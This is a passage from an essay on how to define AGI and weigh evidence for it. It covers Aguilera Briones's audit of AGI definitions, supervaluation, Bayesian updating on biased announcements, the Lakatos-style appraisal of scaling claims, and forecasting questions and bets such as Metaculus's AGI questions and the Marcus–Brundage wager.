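In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposed a method for judging the definitions themselves. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the result; whether it requires breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust to suit a favoured model; whether it states if the system must act on its own; whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with; and whether its meaning stays the same over time.

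Aguilera Briones does not calculate a total score, because a single number would hide what people disagree about. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who decides that a system has met it, who gains from the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. The charter, DeepMind's levels, the ten human abilities and learning efficiency each belong to a different family. The fifth family, "performance superiority", covers any claim that a system matches or beats people across cognitive tasks. The ten abilities and learning efficiency did best, with high ratings on three of the five criteria, and performance superiority did worst, with low ratings on four.

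Aguilera Briones then tested the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim could be certified only under the performance family of definitions. Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers on a broad scale. DeepMind's researchers had placed the models they evaluated below "competent", and the claim was not certified under the other two families. The argument sounds stronger than it is because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult", which for Hendrycks and colleagues implies full marks in all ten abilities, but lets the person making it pick the tasks.

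The audit is useful for understanding the events of September. Huang sells the chips, and Nvidia owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI wrote its own definition, appointed no one to certify it, and can revise it privately. ARC Prize designs its games and also judges what success at them means. Marcus, who wrote the ten-ability definition with 32 others, has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. Aguilera Briones adds that an interest does not make anyone wrong, and the *Nature* comment illustrates this, because it was written by people working at a university and reached much the same conclusion as Huang.

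The results deserve less confidence than the questions. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody else has checked whether the ratings can be reproduced. The author acknowledges this, calls the paper a plausibility argument, and admits that the performance definition is a reconstruction that no single person had proposed. Yet performance definitions were the only family under which the claim held. The reconstruction lets claimants choose their own tasks, so its low ratings were almost guaranteed. A serious performance definition, with its tasks fixed in advance, might have rated much higher.

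The evidence, from 2024 and 2025, is also out of date. The case against AGI under the learning-efficiency definitions rested largely on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, where the best entry scored 24 percent. OpenAI reports 95.0 percent for Astra on that benchmark, although without the contest's limit on computing power. Anyone who still denies AGI on these grounds needs newer reasons, such as ARC Prize's point that its games are closed-ended.

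### True, false or neither

Supervaluation, an approach to vague language that Kit Fine developed in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975), suits this disagreement. It uses sharpenings, which are precise meanings compatible with the way people use a vague word. A sharpening of "tall", said of a man, might be "over 180 centimetres". According to this approach, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable cut-offs for "tall" run from 180 to 190 centimetres, "he is tall" is true of a man of 200 centimetres, false of a man of 165, and neither true nor false of a man of 185.

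Each row of the table can be treated as one way to make "AGI" precise. "A pocket calculator is AGI" is false under all five definitions. "Astra is AGI" is true by the standard of the *Nature* comment. It is false under the learning-efficiency definition if skills can be physical, since Astra has no body and can't learn to ride a bicycle, and it is probably false under the ten-abilities definition. If the *Nature* standard and at least one of those stricter definitions are both acceptable, "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false.

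An "undetermined" verdict in the table means that evidence is missing. On any exact version of the charter's definition, Astra either does or does not outperform people at most valuable work, but we lack the trials to tell which. More testing would settle that question. If acceptable definitions really do conflict, however, no amount of testing would settle whether "Astra is AGI" is true, because the answer depends on which meaning we choose.

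Under supervaluation, many statements about AGI are still true. "If Astra is AGI, so is any system that matches it in every ability and learns as efficiently" is true on all five definitions, even though "Astra is AGI" may be neither true nor false. More strangely, "either Astra is AGI or it is not" is also true, because it holds on every definition, even when neither half is true by itself. Some philosophers find this unacceptable. But supervaluation does explain why people can argue sensibly about which models are closer to AGI without agreeing on where it begins.

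The scaling claim has the same problem. Axios reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to date. Even if everyone agreed that scale alone had produced it, "scaling has produced AGI" would still be neither true nor false as long as "Astra is AGI" was neither true nor false. Someone who had named one of the five definitions beforehand would at least need only evidence to judge the claim.

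### Who decides what is acceptable

The verdict depends on which precise definitions count as acceptable. The *Nature* standard is the only one in the table that supports Brockman and Huang, so they would be right if we excluded all the others. No regulator or scientific body has the authority to make that choice, and "acceptable" is itself vague.

A definition should at least get the clear cases right, by excluding a chess program and counting an ordinary adult as generally intelligent. Huang's definition from March does badly, because hardly anyone could create a billion-dollar company, while a program that was good only at trading shares conceivably might. More respectable definitions also exclude almost everyone. No individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as the charter requires, and very few people match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, as DeepMind's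 "competent" level requires.

Defenders of those definitions can reply that AGI describes machines. One model can run as a million copies in a million different jobs, so it makes sense to compare it with a workforce instead of a person. This reply seems fair, but it assumes a purpose for the term that people interested in minds rather than labour markets may not share.

Aguilera Briones's stricter criteria would probably exclude the *Nature* standard, at least until its supporters chose a cut-off, and so remove the only "yes" in the table. But the criteria suit one purpose, reaching public verdicts that independent judges can agree on, and Aguilera Briones accepts that other purposes would call for weighting them differently. A regulator who wants an early warning can tolerate false alarms and might prefer a loose definition, while a forecaster needs a definition that follows measurable trends.

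It is sensible to choose a definition that suits the purpose. An employer thinking of replacing staff has good reason to use something like the charter's definition, and needn't care whether a model can keep a musical beat, which is part of the hearing test for Hendrycks and colleagues. A psychologist comparing minds might well have the opposite priorities. Once the purpose is clear, few enough definitions may remain for "Astra is AGI" to be plainly true or false, though some people would rather drop the word. There is still a risk that someone will establish the claim for one purpose and others will rely on it for another. An investor who reads "AGI has arrived" will probably think of machines that can do most paid work, but the evidence so far supports the claim only in the much weaker sense used in the *Nature* comment.

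## How much evidence is worth when the target is elastic

When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, anyone unsure about the scaling claim had to decide how much to change their mind. That depends on how good the model was and whether Huang would have announced the same thing about a worse one. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much the announcement should change their mind.

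### Updating on a success

A person who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false gives it a prior probability of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. To update on new evidence, they work out how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the Bayes factor. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this factor.

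Suppose the claim is that scaling will produce AGI by 2035, and an independent panel has published a test for AGI in advance. If the claim is true, a model will pass with probability 0.7, since even a good test can miss a real success. If it is false, a model will still pass with probability 0.1, perhaps through a loophole. When a model passes, the Bayes factor is 0.7/0.1 = 7, so even odds become 7 to 1 and the probability of the claim rises from 50 to 87.5 percent.

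A company that replaced the panel might announce success almost whatever happens, with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The factor would then be 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the announcement would raise the probability only to 53 percent. Matching one pass from the panel would take 17 such announcements from companies that decided independently.

A determined sceptic's denial is also weak evidence. If the sceptic would deny success with probability 0.85 when the claim is true and 0.95 when it is false, a denial multiplies the odds by about 0.89, which lowers the probability from 50 to 47 percent. An elastic target therefore weakens evidence in both directions. Someone who hears from the company and then from the sceptic ends up almost exactly back at 50 percent.

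A verdict is stronger evidence when it goes against the judge's usual leaning. If the sceptic concedes success, the factor is 0.15/0.05 = 3, and the probability rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the company admits failure, the factor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the probability falls from 50 to 33 percent.

Even mild leniency makes an announcement of success much weaker evidence. Suppose the panel keeps its test but excuses half of the models that fail. It then announces success with probability 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false, so an announcement raises the probability that the claim is true to only 61 percent.

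Updating on the scores rather than the announcement avoids relying on a biased judge, but somebody still has to estimate how probable those scores were if the claim was true, which is hard to do honestly once the scores are out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains a technical version of this problem for Bayesians. Evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, but a fact that everybody already knows has a probability of one and so can't raise it. The philosopher Colin Howson proposed calculating as if the fact were still unknown. For GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's games, that means asking what probability one would have given such a score in August 2026. Few people wrote down an answer then, and people tend to remember their past expectations in their own favor.

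### Predicting a result and fitting one

Most arguments about scaling rely on results that people already knew when they settled on their version of the claim. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, and have argued for almost two centuries over whether the difference matters.

Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) uses a well-known coin example to defend the view that evidence counts for more when it was predicted. One person watches 99 tosses, which look random, writes them down and adds that the next will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both forecast heads for the last toss, but almost everyone would trust the second person more. Copying down 99 results takes no ability to foresee them, while the chance of guessing them all correctly is about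 one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even someone who had put the odds against anybody foreseeing coin tosses at a billion to one should now believe that the second person can.

John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains the difference without relying on dates. A theory usually has a core idea and some adjustable constants. In the 19th century, physicists who thought that light was a wave passed sodium light through two slits and calculated its wavelength from the spacing of the bright and dark bands. The bands could not then count as support for the wave theory, because the physicists had needed them to complete it. They supported that particular wavelength only assuming that light was a wave. But if the same wavelength gave the right pattern in a different experiment, the result would support the core idea too. Such evidence is "use-novel", meaning that nobody needed it to build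 the theory.

Scaling laws work the same way. The formula L = E + aC^(−k) has three constants, so researchers can usually make it pass through three measured losses even if loss does not follow a power law. A fourth model, much larger than the others, can show that the formula is wrong. The Apple researchers had use-novel evidence in this sense when they fitted benchmark scores from small training runs and then predicted the scores of larger ones.

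Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that accommodation is also suspect because it can lead to overfitting. Data always contain some noise, and a formula with enough adjustable constants will fit the noise as well as the pattern, then predict new cases badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised a measure that corrects for this. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a formula gives to the data, then subtracts one for each adjustable constant. A formula with three constants and a log probability of −20 scores −23. One with eight constants might fit better, at −17, but it scores −25, so the simpler formula should predict better.

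In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers from the first part and correctly predicts the rest. If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. Otherwise, Penny's success is a good sign that she has not overfitted. In the dispute about AGI, we can rarely calculate such scores, because every vague word in the scaling claim can act as an adjustable constant, and nobody knows how many of them a speaker has adjusted without saying so.

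Many philosophers think that prediction has no special value. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible. Howson gave a case in which accommodation is plainly harmless. Someone draws a thousand tickets from an urn, putting each one back, finds that 300 are black, and concludes that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Collins (1994), in *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, also denies that prediction is better in itself, though he accepts that a successful prediction can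 tell us something about the theory. Worrall agrees as far as timing is concerned, and *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that Maher never finds a scientifically important way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In the urn example, the data allow only one sensible conclusion, so the person drawing tickets could not cheat by choosing a convenient one. The statistician and philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study whose researchers had many possible findings to choose from. They compared many details of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. With so many comparisons, some would probably have appeared by chance. Benchmarks offer a similar choice. If a critic searches 50 benchmarks for one where larger models do no better,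 and each has a 5 percent chance of showing this by accident, the critic will find at least one 92 percent of the time. An enthusiast looking for a sudden leap has the same advantage.

Accommodation is weaker evidence when the person could have said many other things to fit the facts. A dated forecast limits those options because its author can't adjust it once it is in print.

### The misbehaving planet

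Even a clear prediction with a date on it can fail without showing that the main idea behind it was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, pointed out that scientists never test a theory alone, but always together with assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of outside influences. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which.

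The philosopher Imre Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave. A physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, and the planet strays from it. Instead of rejecting Newton's laws, the physicist suggests that a second planet, too small for any existing telescope to detect, is pulling on the first. Astronomers spend three years building a better telescope and find nothing. The physicist then proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet, and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds nothing either, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Another satellite finds no such field. After that, either someone proposes yet another explanation or the matter is forgotten. Finding the planet, the cloud or the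 field would have been hailed as a triumph for Newton's theory, but failing to find them was never counted as evidence against it.

The physicist's method has worked before. As Serious Science recounts, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, but there was no such planet, and astronomers lived with the discrepancy for decades until Einstein's theory explained it. Nobody could have known beforehand that an extra planet would explain Uranus's orbit but not Mercury's.

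The scaling debate got an ambiguous result in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The score could mean that large models can't learn new tasks, or that the harness made the model forget between moves what it had learned.

Reasonable people can disagree about such a result because they began with different levels of confidence in scaling. Suppose a model will pass only if scaling gives it the ability and the harness lets it use that ability. A supporter is 90 percent sure of scaling and 60 percent sure of the harness, and treats the two as independent. If the model fails, the supporter's confidence should fall to 78 percent for scaling and 13 percent for the harness. A critic who agrees about the harness but began only 30 percent sure of scaling should end up at 15 percent for scaling and 51 percent for the harness. Both have updated correctly, but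 the supporter mostly blames the harness and the critic mostly blames scaling.

Settling the matter requires testing the harness separately. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, stressed that an experiment reveals only a clash between theories, including those behind the instruments, and that any of them may be the one to replace. OpenAI changed its settings in July and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, so the harness had been part of the problem. But the score was still low, and most of the improvement came with the next model.

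### Leading the facts or lagging behind them

If scientists can always rescue a theory, failed predictions alone cannot separate good theories from bad ones in the way Karl Popper hoped. Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of ideas, such as Newton's laws, that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

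A programme is progressive if these changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away old failures, or if the new predictions keep failing. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos's favourite example of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return. It returned on time decades later, after both men had died. His standard example of failure was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed country, and when it happened in Russia, they came up with an explanation.

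According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a prediction counts as new only if neither rival programmes nor common opinion would have led anyone to expect the result. In Bayesian terms, the result has to be improbable if the programme is wrong. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can also count if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit could then count in Einstein's favour, although astronomers had known about it for decades.

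### What each side predicted

Supporters of scaling protect the core claim that general methods with enough compute will reach AGI, while critics protect the core claim that something fundamental is missing. Both have changed their surrounding assumptions since 2022, when Nando de Freitas declared the game over and Marcus answered that scale alone would not get there.

Jessica Taylor, who checks old AI forecasts every year, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that most of the assessed forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which Taylor marks "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin expected AGI by the end of 2025, and defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, but it did not arrive. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's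 o-series models would in 2025 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. None did that year, though OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of the problems the following September.

The doubters' record is mixed too. Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks he had set with Miles Brundage. Taylor predicted in 2023 that models would keep failing at a type of word puzzle that people find easy, and now admits to having underestimated them, especially the reasoning models. Taylor warns that people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to be optimists, so the list probably makes supporters look worse than they are.

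The table sets out five amendments, with the new predictions they led to.

| Amendment | Made by | New prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning counts as scaling | Supporters | Models will work alone for full days by mid-2026 | Roughly true for software |
| The harness counts as part of the system | OpenAI, July 2026 | Later models will also do much better with its memory settings (implied) | True of Astra |
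| Reinforcement learning counts as scaling, but has almost run out | A critic, November 2025 | Models will make little further progress towards original ideas | False in mathematics |
| Learning new tasks matters more than skill at familiar ones | ARC Prize | Models will fail at unfamiliar games and learn less efficiently than people | True in March 2026, largely false by September |
| Code tools and proof checkers count as symbolic AI | Critics | Models will do much worse where nothing can check their answers | Fits so far, but many supporters expect it too |

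The prediction in the top row comes from the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, who wrote in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for eight hours by mid-2026. By late 2026, leading models were regularly completing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Schrittwieser did not say what kind of work he meant or how reliably the models would do it, so what counts as success is a little elastic too. The success is still some evidence, because a prominent sceptical essay from the same period suggested the opposite outcome.

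That essay, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. It counts reinforcement learning as a form of scaling, as supporters do, and argues that it can't be scaled much further. Increasing it by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, according to a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. The essay also asks why, after trillions of words of output, no language model had produced one correct new idea in any academic field. Within a year, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics.

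Progress continued, but nobody has shown that Ord's calculation was wrong. It assumed that developers would keep using the same methods, and much of the progress of 2026 came from better ones. In 2022, Marcus relied on a manuscript's similar estimate that mastering one popular set of tests by scaling would take over a quarter of America's annual electricity. Such calculations are good arguments against scaling with unchanged methods, but they are poor forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Supporters who cite the progress of 2026 against them have to admit that scaling in the narrow sense did not produce it.

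Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, avoids this difficulty by listing his ideas separately. In 2025 he named transformer-based language models, larger-scale pretraining, reasoning and the use of more kinds of data, and predicted that no other new trends would emerge by 2035. He treats reasoning as separate from scaling. This makes his claim much broader than the one critics attacked in 2022, but also much easier to refute, since a single important new idea before 2035 would be enough.

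The evidence so far gives little support to the critics' amendment about symbolic AI. Marcus felt vindicated when Astra wrote symbolic descriptions of its games, but de Freitas had forecast such behaviour too. If both sides expected the result, the Bayes factor is close to one. The two theories differ over where the symbols come from. Marcus's older position suggests that engineers have to build them in, and Astra's engineers apparently did not.

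Counting proof checkers as symbolic AI is more promising, because people wrote the rules of logic into these programs. Critics who give the checkers much of the credit for AI's success in mathematics should expect models to do badly at research that no program can check. The models' failures at open-ended research in 2026 fit this prediction, but supporters can explain them just as well, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. A more informative test would take away the proof checker and the code interpreter and measure how much mathematics a model could still do. If critics predicted a collapse and supporters a small loss, the result would be evidence against one side.

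On this record, supporters so far have the more progressive programme as a guide to what AI will be able to do next. But they have partly relied on adding methods to the recipe, so their successes are weak evidence about scaling alone. Critics gained ground in the spring of 2026, when models failed at unfamiliar games as critics had predicted, but they lost most of that advantage in September. They still have a good case that models are poor at inventing methods. Almost none of this evidence concerns AGI itself, since the predictions that came true were about working days, memory settings and games.

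### How long to wait

If supporters went ten years without a successful new prediction, Lakatos would call their programme degenerating, but he would not tell them to abandon it. He thought new programmes might need decades to produce anything, and that old ones could recover.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, attacked this in the same 1970 collection. He pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit. But any limit is open to the objection Lakatos himself had made to giving up after one failed test, which is that scientists could reasonably wait a little longer.

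Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. He allowed people to stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing and kept its record public. Feyerabend thought this conceded everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the result to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone. Musgrave, who co-wrote the entry, once tried to answer on Lakatos's behalf, but the entry calls the question "still, very much, an open problem".

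History gives some reason to be patient with a theory. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838. In 1974 Lakatos's student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, wrongly judged that the attempt to explain group differences in average IQ by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores had risen enormously between generations of the same populations, which genes could not explain.

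Bayesian updating partly solves this problem, because it can lower confidence in the claim gradually, without a single decisive failure. Suppose supporters of scaling name a new date for AGI every few years, and each date has an 80 percent chance of passing without success if their claim is true and a 95 percent chance if it is false. Each missed date then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.84. After five misses, if each is independent of the others, someone who began at 50 percent confidence should be at about 30. This doesn't refute the claim, but each extension has made it less probable. The calculation only works if supporters name dates, because a prediction that AGI will arrive eventually has no deadline to miss.

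A time limit is also easier to justify for a fixed version of a claim than for a whole programme. Supporters can accept that "AGI by 2030 with this recipe" was false and keep working towards AGI by 2040. Investors and governments can set their own limits, based on what they can afford to lose, without deciding whether the programme is finished. But they would need an accurate record of the programme's failures, and much of that record currently depends on volunteers such as Taylor.

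## Questions, bets and contracts that fix the target in advance

A missed date can count against a claim only if somebody wrote down the date and what had to happen by then. Forecasters do this routinely. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events, had a question on how full Italy's gas storage would be on 15 May 2026, according to the European database AGSI. The median forecast was 54.7%, and the question was resolved using the database's figure of 54.26%.

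A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling it. Good criteria specify what has to happen, by when, and which source or person decides. Once the outcome is known, the site's staff settle the question, and forecasters score points according to how much probability they gave to what happened. If events don't fit the criteria, the staff can settle the question as "ambiguous", and nobody scores. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster spreads probability over many dates, and the site combines the answers. The median is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of happening, according to the combined forecast.

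A question about AGI is easy to word clearly if it concerns only what people say. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI resolved as "no". But a company's claim is poor evidence about its model. Four other attempts were more ambitious and tried to specify what the machine itself must do.

### Four tests from 2020

One is a Metaculus question from January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, chose tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. (Anthony is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site.) A single system has to do all of the following:

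- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal for chatbots;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asks what "it" refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
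- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game, which excludes four separate programs presented as one.

The question originally called such a system "an artificial general intelligence", and the old title is still in the page's web address. Metaculus later weakened the label to "weakly general AI" but kept the test the same. People usually accuse each other of the reverse, changing the test while keeping the word.

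At one point the median forecast was January 2026, which The Decoder noted was about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, but it then began to move later.

| Date of forecast | Median date for "weakly general AI" |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

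The date moved back by about two years while AI was improving quickly, but much of that delay is arithmetic. In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that the system would appear by 20 November 2025, 50 percent by 7 February 2027 and 75 percent by 4 December 2029. When 20 November passed without it, the first 25 percent was ruled out. The new median was the date that split the remaining 75 percent in half, which was where the old forecast had reached 62.5 percent. If the probability was spread evenly between the known dates, that was around July 2028. So someone who had learned nothing about AI in those five months, except that the question was still open, should have moved the median back by about 17 months.

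The same calculation for June 2026 gives a median in early 2029. The Metaculus median that month was June 2028, so forecasters had probably seen some good news in the meantime, though not enough to make up for the time that had passed.

Much of the progress also had little to do with the remaining tests. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the exam, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the question requires one model to pass all four tests. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is also a problem. It made sense for a system trained on a small, known dataset, but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than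 ten, and outsiders cannot check how many.

A current model may well be able to explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 game, but a developer has little to gain from proving it when customers are asking about office work.

### The medal nobody can win

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge trying to catch the machine can look for its weak points, which an exam paper cannot do. GPT-4.5 succeeded in 2025 in five-minute chats with students and members of an online panel, but it is debatable whether that was hard enough. Metaculus has said it interprets the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests gave the chatbots Winograd sentences.

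The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver medal. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on the organisers awarding the medal. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. Metaculus settled the question as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

The question about weakly general AI survived because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, and somebody else could run one. But that wording also left the site's staff to decide which tests are similar enough.

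### The stricter question

Metaculus has a harder version, about the first "general AI system". The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and sound, and the judges are told to try to identify the machine. The system must also use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90 percent on a broad set of academic questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

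Even these criteria leave room for judgement. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The question can be settled by a demonstration, by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he chooses, or just by a confident and credible statement from the developers.

Between October 2025 and the later 2026 forecast, the median for this question moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to 8 November 2030, while the median for the weaker question moved only six weeks earlier. Part of the difference is again arithmetic, because each passing year removes more probability from a near date than from a distant one. But the difference also suggests that the weaker question is no longer a good guide to how fast forecasters think AI is improving.

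A system that few people would call AGI could settle either question. A developer could train one language model specifically on Winograd sentences, exam questions and Montezuma's Revenge, and it might pass without being much good at anything else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a tiny prediction market on whether the stricter question has this problem. Its traders give a 76 percent chance that the market's author would not feel comfortable calling whatever system settles that question AGI. With so few traders, the estimate is weak evidence, but the market is an example of how people get around an exact rule they distrust by asking someone whether the result feels right.

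### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* relied more heavily on judges. On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI after six years, bet Gary Marcus that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if they can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they can't.

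Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 should be more than about 91 percent sure of winning (20,000/22,000). The announcement says that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and shouldn't be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. Both men also promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

They expected an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks:

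- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twist;
- answer questions about a new novel;
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two need an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not a programmer.

The other four are at the limit of human ability:

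- write Pulitzer-calibre books;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

To win, Brundage therefore needs at least two successes from the last group. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, which depend heavily on taste, AI must complete all the other tasks. A reader commented at the time that the tasks with prizes in their names went well beyond what AGI should require, and that Marcus had got a good deal. Very few people could do those tasks, so the list as a whole demands more than ordinary human intelligence. But the two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would rule it out.

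Both sides have to agree on the judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. To solve the Montezuma's Revenge problem, the bet doesn't count a task as failed merely because no company has worked on it. The judges decide whether it was technically feasible by the deadline at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Systems can be tailored somewhat to the tasks, but ten completely separate systems are not allowed. This flexibility means the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done if somebody had tried.

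The two men later clarified some of the wording. The biographies and obituaries should have the length and quality of a New York Times obituary. The task on proofs originally covered "arbitrary" ones, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. It now covers proofs that use only theorems and definitions already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or close enough to reach with a limited amount of extra reading, though that amount is still "TBA". AI would have to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. Both men made these sensible changes in public long before the deadline, but the changes show how hard it is to get even a mathematical task right the first time.

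Marcus (2026), one of the two parties to the bet, put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. He wrote this on 2 September, with just over a year of the bet left and the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Translating proofs looks the most achievable of the hardest four tasks on the public evidence. OpenAI has described how Astra formalised a long argument that another model had produced, though the judges would want to see 20 papers. Astra also needed fewer moves than people on most levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. That is clearly relevant to learning video games, but those games are small and turn-based, and the bet covers almost any game. Leading models often finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, but "reliably bug-free" is a much higher standard, which a good deal of professional software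 would fail.

AI has also solved open problems in mathematics. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the judges would have to decide whether such a result can be "Nobel-caliber", whether it shifted a paradigm, and how much people helped. Agents did much worse at open-ended AI research in 2026.

Evidence on the remaining tasks is thinner. In the test of ten human abilities, GPT-5 did very well at reading and writing, a good sign for novels, but badly at recalling what it knew without making things up. Invented facts would ruin an obituary or a legal brief. Newer models that can look up each source before citing it may do better, but a useful trial would have to check every claim in a large number of documents. To test models on films, the judges would need new releases that no model could have read about. Even the Academy's own voters disagree every year about whether a screenplay deserves an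 Oscar.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that such a system could use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

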